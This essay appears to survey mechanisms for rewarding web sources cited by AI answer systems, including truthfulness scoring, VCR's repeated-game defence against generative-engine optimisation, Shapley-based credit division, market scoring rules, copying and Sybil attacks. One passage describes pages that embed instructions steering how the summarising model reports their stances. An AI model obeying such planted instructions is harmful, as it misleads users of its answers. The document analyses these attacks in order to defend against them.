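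A second premise is that, given the truth, one page's errors do not make another's more likely. Pages that copy each other violate this premise, so Jiang and colleagues propose removing near-duplicates before scoring. Their own four faithful pages were all rewrites of one passage, so they agreed for the same reason copied pages do.

The other pages must also be informative on average. Jiang and colleagues consider this a weak requirement because search has already filtered out many of the worst pages, but it could easily fail for an obscure bridge. Suppose two of the other six pages are as reliable as the honest source in Case A and the other four are just as reliably wrong, perhaps because they repeat one model's mistakes. M is then negative, and the honest page's expected score is −0.09. Jiang and colleagues accept that when ten pages say one thing and an equally credible page says the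 opposite, the pages alone give no reason to believe the one page. They propose giving more weight to agreement with sources that have earned trust before, so that the highways office could outweigh ten blogs. The theorems' guarantee that honesty is best also holds only when the other pages are informative on average.

TTS also relies on the model to read stances correctly. In the test, the model was instructed to use "no stance" very sparingly, which makes honest uncertainty hard to record. In Case B, a page that gives a 21 percent chance of closure neither supports nor contradicts "the bridge will be open". Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied people who have a finely graded signal but can report only one of two answers. Under several well-known rules, most of the equilibria that exist with two-valued signals disappear in this setting. Monroe also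 designed a more robust rule, which gives the designer more choice over where people draw the line between the two answers.

Pages can also directly influence how the model reads them. The majority rule gave the four uninformative pages high scores, which shows that the model usually followed their instruction to report a contradiction. That instruction gained them nothing under TTS, but a page could instead tell the model to report support for whatever claims the model judges true, and so get informative stances without any checking. Jiang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the extracted stance matches what the page contributes to the summary.

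Finally, producers in the model care only about inclusion, but the ferry company also cares about what the answer says because it has $200 in fares at stake. With the scores from the Natural Questions test, a page can reverse 22 percent of its stances and still average 0.06. The company could tell the truth about 19 claims, lie about the closure, and stay in the pool that the summariser reads. An invented claim that no other page mentions would not lower its score, because the other pages take no stance on it.

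### Why penalties alone stall

TTS handles one question at a time, but producers can revise their pages after seeing what gets cited. Jiang and colleagues leave that repeated game to future work. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO research, describes two attempts to model longer-run behaviour. One models the choice to attack as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma to find when rivals would cooperate. In the other, combining citation with payment can keep producers investing in content.

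VCR, a 2026 proposal, models a repeated game between a producer and an answer system. In each round, the producer rewrites pages to gain citations. The system compares the old and new versions, infers rules that describe the rewriting, such as "puts its main claims first", and treats pages that fit these rules as suspicious. The producer adapts in the next round. VCR treats this as a Stackelberg game with partial monitoring. It is a Stackelberg game because one side moves and the other responds, and monitoring is partial because the system sees the changed pages but not the producer's plan.

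In the model, quality raises a page's chance of citation, and a penalty lowers it in proportion to signs of manipulation. For small penalties, the best strength is approximately

(B − ρF) / D,

or zero if this is negative. B is how much visibility a slight penalty takes away from manipulated pages, and ρ is the correlation between quality and signs of manipulation. F is the cost of demoting good pages that happen to show the same signs, and D measures how quickly extra strength loses its value. With B = 0.2, F = 0.5 and D = 1, the best penalty is 0.2 when quality and signs of manipulation are unrelated, 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2, and zero when it reaches 0.4.

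Good pages also have clear headings and exact figures, so the correlation may well be positive. Once it is high enough, the system does best not to penalise anyone. A penalty is also less effective when the system misidentifies the producer's method. In the simulations, rewritten pages soon resembled authentic sources and lacked the usual marks of GEO.

### Credit for checkable facts

VCR rewards checkable facts in addition to applying the penalty. A language model compares a page with its earlier version and counts the concrete details, such as prices or names, that the earlier version does not support. It also counts the facts that the earlier version does support and the new one makes easier to find, for example by moving a price from the last paragraph to the first. Each of these supported facts earns credit, up to a cap, on the same scale as the penalties. The system then reorders the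 pages it has retrieved without removing any. VCR's term for this is soft re-ranking.

They prove that a small reward makes the producer put effort into checkable facts, and that both this effort and the resulting benefit to the system and its users are proportional to the reward. The producer's own payoff changes only in proportion to the square of the reward, a negligible change when the reward is small. The proof assumes that adding such facts affects neither the page's other qualities nor its signs of manipulation, and it applies only near the starting point.

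VCR makes its comparisons before anyone asks a question, once for each changed page, so it adds little delay to the answer. TTS has to compare every page with the claims for each question.

### Results against three other defences

The tests of VCR used five-round games on three sets of up to 1,000 questions, with five candidate pages per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns writing the answers. The tests compared VCR with three alternatives: a prompt defence, which labels suspicious pages, moves them down and warns the model about them; hard rejection, which removes suspicious pages; and a keyword filter, which deletes 24 phrases typical of GEO.

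The main measure adds the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence takes away to the percentage by which those pages end up more or less visible than the originals were. VCR had the highest total in all nine combinations of questions and models, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points. It also kept producers' visibility within five points of the original level in every combination.

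The total is easy to misread. The table shows the results for shopping questions with Gemini, with the original pages' visibility set to 100. The two visibility columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defence | Visibility after rewriting, defence off | Visibility after rewriting, defence on | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt defence | 101 | 98 | 0.7 |
| Hard rejection | 99 | 49 | −0.6 |
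| Keyword filter | 99 | 100 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 119 | 102 | 16.6 |

The published total is the gain that rewriting would bring with the defence off, multiplied by the share of visibility the defence leaves in place, so a defence that does nothing keeps the whole gain. Turning VCR off in the final round, with the same rewritten pages, would therefore raise its total from 16.6 to 19.4. VCR did usefully reduce a 19 percent gain to 2 percent. But the other defences were tested on rewrites that gained almost nothing, so their low totals don't show that they would have handled the rewrites VCR faced any worse.

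Direct measures of quality are better evidence, and they show smaller differences. On the shopping questions, a language model gave the rewritten pages an average grade of 0.760 under VCR and between 0.724 and 0.741 under the other defences. The answers scored 0.520 under VCR and between 0.506 and 0.515 under the others. In one example, by the fifth round under the prompt defence, a page about video games included the phrase "over 100 unique dinosaurs" and had four to six unsupported claims, compared with one under VCR.

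The total also weights producers' visibility and user protection equally. Hard rejection does best if protection counts for more than about 60 percent of the total. In simulations of competing publishers, Dekel and colleagues similarly found that the best way to share out attribution depended on the weight given to publishers' welfare. Winner-takes-all did best when that weight was low, softmax when it was high, and the linear rule when the aims were more evenly balanced.

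### Removing parts and revealing the rule

VCR's designers tested the system with one part removed at a time. Without the penalty, the total turned negative, which they attribute to producers collecting credit with nothing to restrain their manipulation. The total stayed near zero without the credit, and also when the model writing the answer got the same information in its instructions but the system didn't reorder the pages.

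The designers also told the producer how VCR works and let it optimise against the rule for several rounds. The total fell but stayed well above that of the prompt defence. They argue that the easiest way to exploit a rule that credits only supported facts is to bring out more supported facts. If a disclosed formula holds up this well, there is less reason to keep one secret, as Google does. However, the producer in the test was one language model, and real producers would have much longer to find weaknesses.

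In another test, the producer created a separate web page to support its invented claims. When the system accepted that page as evidence, the producer earned almost no extra credit, but a substantial share of the inventions went undetected. VCR therefore accepts only the earlier version of the page being scored as evidence. The designers also considered crediting signs of authority, such as naming a source, but most of the added content of this kind could not be verified, so rewarding it would have encouraged producers to invent sources.

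*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends testing GEO with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the competing pages rewritten. VCR's tests instead vary the rewriting method, the quality of the target page and the number of rounds. The tests model only one answer system and one group of producers.

### What each design counts as a good source

The careful source, the copier and the fabricator fare differently under the two designs.

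| | TTS | VCR |
|---|---|---|
| Careful source | Scores well if enough other pages cover the same claims and are mostly right | Earns no credit for a new page, and a newly checked fact counts as unsupported |
| Copier | Scores about as well as the page it copies | Earns credit for bringing out facts from its own earlier version |
| Fabricator | Scores near zero if it contradicts mostly reliable pages | Faces a penalty for inventions added in a revision, but can earn credit for those in the first version |

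Under TTS, a good source is one whose stances help predict those of other sources. If the careful source and the copier both pass the threshold, they get the same exposure, but the careful source has spent 2 cents more. A fabricator who copies most of a reliable page and changes one fact also passes.

VCR counts a source as good if it makes its existing facts easier to find without adding unsupported ones. Its designers acknowledge that this measures support in the earlier version, not truth, and that producers may split or repeat facts to reach the cap on credit. A fabricator could also hide invented closure times at the bottom of a new page and move them to the top a week later. When the page is new, VCR has no earlier version to compare it with, so only the penalty for suspicious features applies.

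The careful source has the opposite problem when it updates its page. Suppose it phones the highways office on Friday, learns that the closure now ends at noon, and adds the new time. The earlier version lacks that time, so the comparison counts it as unsupported, just as it would an invented one. An answer system could tell the two apart if it checked the change against the highways office's own notices, but the VCR paper leaves trusted outside evidence to future work.

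## Measuring what a source adds

Neither Truthful Text Summarization nor VCR gives the careful source extra exposure for its phone call. A payer who wants to reward the call needs to know how much it improved the answer.

Let V(S) be the value to the reader of the answer that a system can write from a set of sources S. The marginal contribution of a source is

V(S with the source) − V(S).

A source is novel here if this difference is above zero. Recency and rarity are poor substitutes for this test. A page published this morning may repeat yesterday's closure notice, while a ten-year-old engineering drawing may be the only source for the bridge's weight limit. Only one page may give the colour of the railings, but no driver needs it. A page can also differ from all the others because it is wrong, and then its contribution is negative.

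To apply this definition, the payer must choose how to judge V and which sources S already contains when the new one arrives. The choice of V matters because an invented closure raises V if answers are judged by how convincing a reader finds them, but lowers it if they are judged by whether they are true.

### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out takes S to be every other source, so it pays each source the value of the full answer minus the value of the answer without that source. Suppose a newspaper and the highways office's website both report the closure, and either alone is enough for a correct answer worth 10 cents. Removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out pays both nothing. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, point out that a payer who dropped both sources because of these numbers would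 lose the whole answer.

Leave-one-out can also pay sources more in total than the answer is worth. If one page reports that the bridge closes on the day of the marathon, and another gives the marathon's date as Saturday, a driver needs both to know when the bridge closes. Removing either page makes the answer worthless, so each page earns 10 cents and the payer spends 20 cents on an answer worth 10.

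The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a source's marginal contribution over every order in which the sources could arrive. If the newspaper arrives first, it adds 10 cents and the website adds nothing. If the website arrives first, the amounts are reversed, so each earns 5 cents on average. The two marathon pages also earn 5 cents each, because the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 10 cents.

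The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set out for AI answers:

- Efficiency: the sources' shares add up to the value of the full answer.
- Symmetry: two sources that would add the same amount to every set of other sources get equal shares.
- Null player: a source that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two parts, a source's share is the sum of its shares of the parts.

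Leave-one-out violates only the first of these properties. Additivity lets a payer divide the value of each answer separately and add up a source's shares at the end of the month.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly means writing and grading an answer for every possible set of sources. That takes 63 answers for six sources and more than a million for twenty. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the work by grouping similar documents, calculating a value for each group, and dividing it equally within the group. They tested this method on 48 questions about Amazon products, each answered from eight customer reviews. They also compared two simpler methods with the exact values. An equal split was wrong by more than 150 percent on average, and a split by each review's relevance to the question by more than 30 percent. The relevance split is inaccurate because it scores each document in isolation,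 so a second copy of a relevant review counts as much as the first.

Asking the model which source it relied on takes even less computation, but the answer is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, when asked this on 200 questions, named the document whose removal would most change its answer only 26 percent of the time.

The core is an older alternative to the Shapley value. A set of payments is in the core if every group of sources gets at least the value it could have produced alone. Often no such payments exist. For example, the newspaper and the website could each produce 10 cents of value alone, but there are only 10 cents to share. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) therefore minimizes the largest shortfall of any group, which here gives each source 5 cents, as the Shapley value does. The choice between the two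 methods matters more when sources overlap in complicated ways and some of them could leave together.

### How MaxShapley divides the credit

MaxShapley avoids rewriting the answer by choosing a simple form for V. It starts from the finished answer and works in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into key points, such as "the bridge closes at 6 a.m. on Saturday", and removes repetitions.
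2. The model scores how well each source supports each key point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (complete support).
3. The value of a set of sources is the support that the best source in the set gives to each key point, averaged over the key points.
4. For each key point, the method sorts the sources by score and divides the value in slices.

Suppose one key point has two sources, with scores of 0.6 and 1.0. Both supply the first 0.6 of support, so they get 0.3 each. Only the stronger source supplies the remaining 0.4, which brings its share to 0.7. Averaging what each source adds over the two possible arrival orders gives the same shares. If the weaker source arrives first, it adds 0.6 and the stronger adds 0.4. If the stronger arrives first, it adds 1.0 and the weaker adds nothing.

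With more sources the method scans up the sorted list and divides each slice among all the sources that reach it. If v₁ is the lowest of m scores and v₂ the next, the source in position r gets

v₁/m + (v₂ − v₁)/(m − 1) + … + (vᵣ − vᵣ₋₁)/(m − r + 1).

This is the exact Shapley value for the chosen V, and computing it requires no model calls beyond the scoring. With six sources and five key points, there are 30 scores.

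Patel and colleagues tested it with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that two people had labelled as relevant or not. The Jaccard index measured the overlap between the sources the method picked and those the people picked, as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, compared the method's ranking with the exact Shapley ranking.

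| | HotPotQA | MuSiQUE | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Reasoning over Wikipedia | Two-step questions | Web searches |
| Overlap with human labels, against exact Shapley | Higher | Comparable (0.88) | Higher |
| Agreement with the exact ranking | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Tokens KernelSHAP used for the same agreement | 7 to 9 times as many | 7 to 9 times as many | 4 times as many |

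KernelSHAP is a standard approximation that tests a sample of the possible sets. MaxShapley used less than 6 percent as many tokens as exact Shapley. Leave-one-out had an overlap of only 0.52 on HotPotQA.

The approximation may have matched people better than the exact calculation did because the exact method has to grade many whole answers, and the grades are unstable. In one case, two answers said in almost the same words that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist, and the model consistently gave one of them 0.3 and the other 1.0. Scoring one source against one short statement is easier, but the way a model splits the answer into statements still affects how much each source earns. On 30 questions from each dataset, skipping the step that removes repetitions raised the overlap by 0.13 on MuSiQUE and lowered it by 0.02 and 0.05 on the other two.

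### Credit for a false answer

MaxShapley measures how well each source supports the answer the system gave. If a fabricator's page leads the system to write "the bridge is open on Saturday", that sentence becomes a key point. The page supports it completely and gets all the credit, while the careful source that reported the closure gets nothing. Scores can't fall below zero, so no source can lose by misleading a driver.

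Exact Shapley can penalise the fabricator only if the grader has the correct answer. Patel and colleagues gave the exact method the correct answer in their tests whenever the dataset had one, but a payer who has that answer could use a scoring rule instead.

MaxShapley makes later corrections easy because it divides the credit for each key point separately. A payer who holds the money for a week could cancel the payments for one false sentence without recalculating the rest.

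### Contribution compared with what?

Whether a source adds anything depends on how many others the payer compares it with. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace designed at Microsoft Research that splits news articles into single facts and comments. It matches identical items across publishers and stores them in an index with each publisher's name and time of publication. When an answer uses a fact, the payer can look up every publisher that reported it.

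Three ways of dividing the money are all Shapley values, under different assumptions about an imaginary reader who goes through the articles one by one. If the reader goes through them in random order and values each fact separately, all publishers of a fact share its value equally. If the reader goes through them in order of publication, the first publisher to report a fact gets all of its value. If the order is random but the reader gains nothing until the answer is complete, most of the money goes to whichever publisher is hardest to replace.

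Suppose an answer worth 10 cents contains two equally useful facts. Twenty publishers report the closure, but only one small site has the Saturday ferry timetable.

| Rule | First to report the closure | Each of the 19 others | The timetable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents | 5 cents |
| First reporter | 5 cents | 0 | 5 cents |
| Hardest to replace | 0.02 cents | 0.02 cents | 9.5 cents |

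Mobius and colleagues applied the three rules to answers to 1,974 searches about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. Among only the articles retrieved for each search, 86 percent of the cited facts and comments seemed to have a single publisher, and all three rules paid almost the same. In the full index, only 27 percent had a single publisher, and the average fact or comment had 22 publishers. Established outlets with large newsrooms then earned 42 percent of the money under equal shares and 46 to 50 percent under the first-reporter rule, while the many small publishers earned less under the first-reporter rule. MaxShapley, as tested, compares six sources, so it would treat many widely reported facts as if only one source had reported them.

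None of these rules requires a fact to be true, as Mobius and colleagues acknowledge. They consider this a small problem because fabricated news is a tiny part of what people read. But nobody has yet paid sources by the fact, and doing so could encourage fabrication. If the timetable site in the example had invented its timetable, it would still earn 9.5 cents. A producer could also make a common fact look unique by wording it so strangely that the matching step misses it.

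Auctions would let buyers put a price on novelty. In Han, Esmaeili and colleagues' *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), AI companies bid for parts of a database of articles. An article is worth nothing extra to a company that already has a similar one, and the seller gives each article to only one buyer. A final step called data burning makes it best for every company to bid its true value, while still guaranteeing at least 63 percent of the maximum total value. The auction gives sources no similar reason to be truthful, since an invented report unlike anything else in the database would sell as well as a true one.

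### Paying each report for improving on the last

Market scoring rules reward people for their marginal contribution to accuracy. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), people report a probability one after another. Once the truth is known, each person gets the score of their own report minus the score of the previous one. Subtracting the previous score keeps the rule proper, just as subtracting a baseline score does.

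The table uses Case A, the quadratic rule and a payment scale of $1.

| | Forecast of closure | Payment if closed | Payment if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer's starting forecast | 30% | | |
| First producer's check finds "closed" | 79% | +45 cents | −54 cents |
| Second producer's independent check finds "closed" | 97% | +4 cents | −31 cents |
| Third producer repeats the forecast unchecked | 97% | 0 | 0 |

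Each intermediate forecast's score is added once and subtracted once, so the payer owes only the last score minus the first. Hanson shows that under the logarithmic rule the expected cost can't exceed the payment scale times the uncertainty (entropy) of the starting forecast. At a scale of $1, that limit is 61 cents in Case A and 33 cents in Case B, however many producers report.

In Case B, a producer who repeats the payer's starting forecast of 10 percent therefore earns nothing. At the quadratic rule's scale of $3.46, the careful source earns 2 cents on average, which equals the cost of the call. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the advantage as not paying twice for the same information. Producers would again need deposits.

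A second call that confirms the first still earns a small reward, because it moves the forecast from 79 to 97 percent. In Case A the first call raises the expected score by 0.126 and the second by 0.037. At a scale of 16 cents, the reward covers the cost of the first call, but the second producer gets only 0.6 cents for a call that costs 2 cents. The payer needs a scale of about 55 cents to get both calls.

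### When a producer should wait

Producers who can choose when to publish may hold information back. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) explains when they do so by distinguishing substitutes from complements. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, like a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. They are complements if each is worth more once you have the other, like the temperature and the dew point, which predict rain well only together.

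Chen and Waggoner prove that in a market scoring rule, traders whose information is substitutes reveal what they know at the first opportunity in every equilibrium. If their information is complements, they delay as long as possible. Both results use strict forms of the definitions that also cover partial disclosure. The total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, so whatever one trader loses another gains. The producer who knows that the bridge closes on marathon day hardly moves the forecast by saying so, and the producer who then adds the date of the marathon collects the reward. Each producer would therefore rather go second, so drivers hear about the closure late.

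Changing the scoring rule can turn the same information from one kind into the other. The table shows how much each of two independent phone calls raises the expected score.

| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, quadratic rule | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| Case A, logarithmic rule | 0.316 | 0.134 |
| Case B, quadratic rule | 0.0058 | 0.0071 |
| Case B, logarithmic rule | 0.030 | 0.028 |

In Case B, under the quadratic rule, the second call is worth more than the first. A "closed" signal raises the belief from 10 to 21 percent, and another call moves a belief of 21 percent more than one of 10 percent. So producers would do better to wait for somebody else to call first. The logarithmic rule avoids this problem when the calls err independently, because the second call then always adds less than the first. Chen and Waggoner found no general way to solve the problem by choosing a different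 rule. Apart from trivial cases, no signals are substitutes under every rule, and some signals are not substitutes under any reasonable rule.

Getting information quickly also takes effort, and in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) people choose how much effort to make. In an ordinary prediction market, they work harder when the first report carries most of the value. Under the paper's own mechanism, which pays each report its marginal value given the other reports, they sometimes work less in that situation, because a second report soon makes the first redundant. The leave-one-out problem can therefore also delay information.

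### Settling a market without a record

Hanson's rule needs the highways office's log. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the log with the last forecast. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last few producers get a flat fee, and everyone before them gets

r · ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′)),

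where r is the final forecast, q the producer's own and q′ the one before it.

Later producers see each report and learn from it, so a producer could try to influence the final forecast by exaggerating. The flat fee is meant to prevent this by ensuring that several later signals come between every scored producer and the final forecast. With enough of these signals, one exaggeration has little effect, and honesty is an equilibrium. The paper's formula for how many are enough gives six in both Case A and Case B. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, q equals q′ and they all earn zero, whereas output agreement rewards uninformed agreement.

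Six phone calls beyond the ones that earn a score is a lot for one small bridge. The calls also have to be independent given the truth, and the model leaves out their cost. A producer on a flat fee has no reason to pay 2 cents for a check, but everyone else's payment depends on that producer's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest putting trusted people in the final places, which in practice would be a kind of audit.

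Nobody has tested the design with real people, and the authors call this the most important next step. The nearest precedent is a market Lehmann describes on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organisers settled on the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected ordinary settlement, so their behaviour isn't evidence of how people trade when they know a market will settle on its own prices. Lehmann also warns that an ordinary market settled this way would be a bubble, with no underlying value to hold prices in place.

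### Where corroboration and novelty conflict

Suppose a reporter spends $300 going through inspection records and reports a crack in the bridge's third pier. A fabricator invents the same crack for 2 cents. No rule based on the pages alone can treat the two differently, for these reasons:

1. The two pages can contain the same words.
2. No other source mentions the crack, and no public record settles the matter.
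3. A score based on agreement depends only on how a claim relates to other sources' claims, so it gives both pages the same amount. With no peers to compare, that amount is zero.
4. A score based on contribution depends only on how the text affects or supports the answer, so it also gives both pages the same amount, which may be large.

If the payment is zero, the reporter never recovers the $300, and if it is more than 2 cents, inventing cracks is profitable. Measuring agreement or contribution better doesn't help, because the problem comes from the first two premises.

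The conflict is milder for a claim that at least two sources make. MaxShapley treats a second supporter as redundant, while Hanson's rule pays it for raising the forecast from 79 to 97 percent. Patel and colleagues describe a variant between the two, in which a key point with t equally good sources is worth 1 + λ(t − 1) instead of 1. At λ = 0.5, two sources share 1.5 and get 0.75 each. A reporter whose story is confirmed still loses a quarter of the payment, but the source that confirms it gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. They note that near-copies would also collect this bonus, so the payer would first have to remove duplicates.

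### Three ways to pay for a claim nobody else makes

The second premise may be true only for now. Other reporters may look at the pier, and the highways office may publish a repair notice, so the payer could hold the money until an independent source confirms the claim. Suppose independent sources confirm 60 percent of true reports within a year and, by luck, 1 percent of invented ones. The payment then has to be $500 for the reporter to recover the $300 on average. Inventing a crack takes 2 cents of work and earns $5 on average. If somebody refutes half of the inventions, a $10 deposit that the reporter loses when a claim is refuted removes the profit.

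Delaying payment therefore works against fabrication, provided that later pages do more than repeat the first. Mentions alone aren't enough, since the invented hot-dog championship got plenty of them. But the reporter has to go a year without payment, and some true stories never get a second reporter because the second one earns so little. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proposes that the platform pay creators once it has seen how much revenue their work brings in, and pay nothing below a threshold, which keeps out spam and unpopular work. This shortens the wait because revenue arrives sooner than confirmation, but a false report of a frightening crack might bring in more revenue than a dull true report.

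The payer can also check the claim itself. Suppose it pays P at once, audits a share a of unique claims, and makes the source of a false one return the money and forfeit a further sum D. Ignoring the 2 cents, inventing claims stops paying when

D ≥ P(1 − a)/a.

With a payment of $300, auditing half the claims requires a penalty of $300, and auditing a tenth requires $2,700. Few local newspapers would put up $2,700 for one story. A good index also shortens the list of claims for possible audits. On the figures from Mobius and colleagues, a payer who looked only at retrieved pages would list 86 percent of cited facts and comments, when only 27 percent belonged there.

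Reputation can replace the deposit. If a newspaper expects at least $2,700 in future profit from the answer system, and would lose it all if an audit exposed a made-up claim, auditing one claim in ten is enough to deter it from making claims up. The payer can judge a source's reputation by checking its ordinary claims, such as weekly closures, against logs or other sources. Reputation is a weaker guide to unusual claims, because a site that reliably calls the highways office may know nothing about cracked piers.

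A source can also profit by sacrificing a good record. The ferry company could report accurately for a year and then invent a crack before a holiday weekend. It keeps the $200 in extra fares even if an audit catches it, so with audits of one claim in ten, deterring the lie would require $4,700 at stake instead of $2,700.

Newcomers have no future income to lose. A resident who photographs the crack in the pier from a rowing boat and posts it on a new website may be the only person who has looked at the pier, but she would have to pay a large deposit, wait for confirmation, or have the payer audit nearly every claim she makes.

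## Copying, collusion and false identities

A claim that only one source makes is hard to pay for because nobody confirms it. Widely repeated claims have the opposite problem, since all the confirmations may come from one place. Producers can create such false confirmation deliberately in three ways:

- **Copying** is restating another source's report without checking the claim. It defeats the reward for effort, because the copier collects what a phone call earned and saves the 2 cents.
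- **Collusion** is agreeing with other producers in advance on what to report. It defeats guarantees based on equilibrium, which say only that no producer gains by changing strategy alone.
- **False identities** are several sites that one producer runs while posing as independent sources, also called a Sybil attack. They defeat rules that treat every source alike, and they let a producer copy from or collude with itself.

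### Extra pages and shared credit

Suppose one key point, the closure on Saturday, is worth 1, and two owners each have a page that fully supports it. Under Shapley division, each owner gets 0.5. If one owner instead publishes three identical pages, each of the four pages gets 0.25, so that owner gets 0.75. An owner with k identical pages against one rival page gets k/(k + 1).

The cost of making pages limits how many copies an owner will make. Suppose the key point earns 10 cents in each of five answers. An owner's second page adds 8.3 cents in total, the third 4.2, the fourth 2.5 and the fifth 1.7. If each page costs 2 cents to make, the owner stops at four pages. A fee of 10 cents per page would prevent even the first copy, but honest sources would have to pay it too.

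Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, found the same weakness in a design for selling training data and proposed a discount for similarity. The payer multiplies each Shapley share by

exp(−λ · total similarity to all other items),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. They prove that λ = ln 2, which halves the payment for every identical item, removes the gain from duplicating one's own data. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* gets the same protection from the Banzhaf value, which averages a source's marginal contribution over all possible sets of other sources instead of all orders of arrival.

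| Share of the key point | One page each (owner / rival) | Owner has three copies (owner / rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.13 |
| Shapley with similarity discount | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.03 |

Honest sources that confirm each other lose money. With the discount, two careful sources that each phoned the highways office share only half of the key point's value. Ten newspapers that did so would together get 0.2 percent of it, or 2 percent under the Banzhaf value. Copying can also harm a competitor. In the table, two extra copies cut the rival's payment by three quarters or more under either remedy, so a company that wanted a newspaper to stop covering the bridge could republish the newspaper's articles.

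Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the payer can't tell who owns what, no rule can both pay out the full value and remove the gain from copying. If four different owners each publish one of the four identical pages, equal treatment gives each owner 0.25. If one owner publishes three of them, the payer can't tell the difference and must pay that owner 0.75.

### Paying clusters instead of pages

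The payer could also group similar pages into clusters and divide the credit among the clusters. Burnat and Davidson tested this on machine learning training data in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026). Owners who submitted copies and near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley division, but 0.96 times under payment by cluster.

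The method works only if false names also have no effect on how the payment is divided within a cluster. If the newspaper and an owner with three copies form one cluster, and the payer splits the cluster's payment equally by page, the owner still gets 0.75 of it.

Clustering also misses an owner who splits one report into different parts. In the marathon example, the two pages share the credit equally because a driver needs both. Suppose the page that reports the marathon-day closure also gives the hours of the closure, which the driver needs too. If the publisher moves the hours to a second site, the driver needs all three pages, and the publisher's share rises from half to two thirds. Similarity software could not detect anything in common between the pages. Burnat and Davidson prove that exact Shapley division always allows such gains, and conclude that detecting them requires other evidence,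 such as linked accounts or identity checks.

A related remedy weights sources so that near-copies have no extra influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) proves that, under every weighting rule of the type it studies, adding one source can raise the weight of another. A producer could therefore still gain, in some cases, from publishing a page only to raise another page's weight.

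### Similar pages and separate checks

All these remedies treat similar pages as suspicious. But two reporters who phone the same office may write almost the same sentence, and a language model can rewrite one report in fifty styles. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can always distinguish copies from independent confirmation.

In Case A, one "closed" report raises the estimated probability of closure to 79 percent. A second report raises it to 97 percent if it comes from a separate call, but leaves it at 79 percent if it is a copy. The payer sees the same two pages either way, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 9 percentage points in one of the two situations.

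Bara also had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, in more than 20,000 calls. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent, aiming for ranges that contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The ranges did so 94 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because each repetition narrowed the range without adding much information. The problem disappeared when 16 estimates came from 16 different memos.

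Removing duplicates by their wording did not solve the problem of copying. When Bara varied how the reports presented their reasoning, the software's count of separate groups changed by 1.4 on average. When he varied the true number of underlying memos by a factor of four, the count changed by only 0.04.

A payer could instead ask each source where its information came from. That would help with honest sources, but a copier who earns more for independent confirmation has an incentive to invent a phone call. Even truthful answers may not reveal a shared origin, for example when two reporters phone different offices that both read from the same outdated timetable.

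### Agreeing on a list of answers

The many-claim rule pays nothing to producers who all write "open" every week. A group can get around this by tossing a coin for each bridge and sharing the resulting list of "open" and "closed", without phoning anybody. Two members always match on the same bridge and match half the time on different bridges, so each pairing of members earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.27 for two honest producers in Case A. A member paired with an honest producer earns zero on average, because the list doesn't depend on the bridges' actual condition.

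If there are 100 producers, k of them are in the group, and the payer averages each producer's score over all the others, the expected payments are

member: 0.5 · (k − 1) / 99

honest producer: 0.27 · (99 − k) / 99.

| Size of the group | Payment to a member | Payment to an honest producer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 36 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 55 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Members outscore honest producers once the group has 36 members. Once it has 55, and honest producers are a minority, each member also earns more than if all 100 producers had been honest. The threshold of 55 ignores the cost of checking. At a payment scale of 20 cents, members who skip the 2-cent calls save enough to lower it to 35.

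A group that only wants money does better by making one call per bridge and sharing the result. Members then earn 0.45 when paired with each other and still earn 0.27 when paired with outsiders. This earns more than separate calls for a group of any size, even two, and more than the coin-toss list if the group has fewer than 85 members. The reports are as accurate as before, but the payer gets only one check of each bridge after paying for many. A group with an outside interest is more dangerous, because it could share honest calls for 99 bridges and agree to lie about the one next to the ferry.

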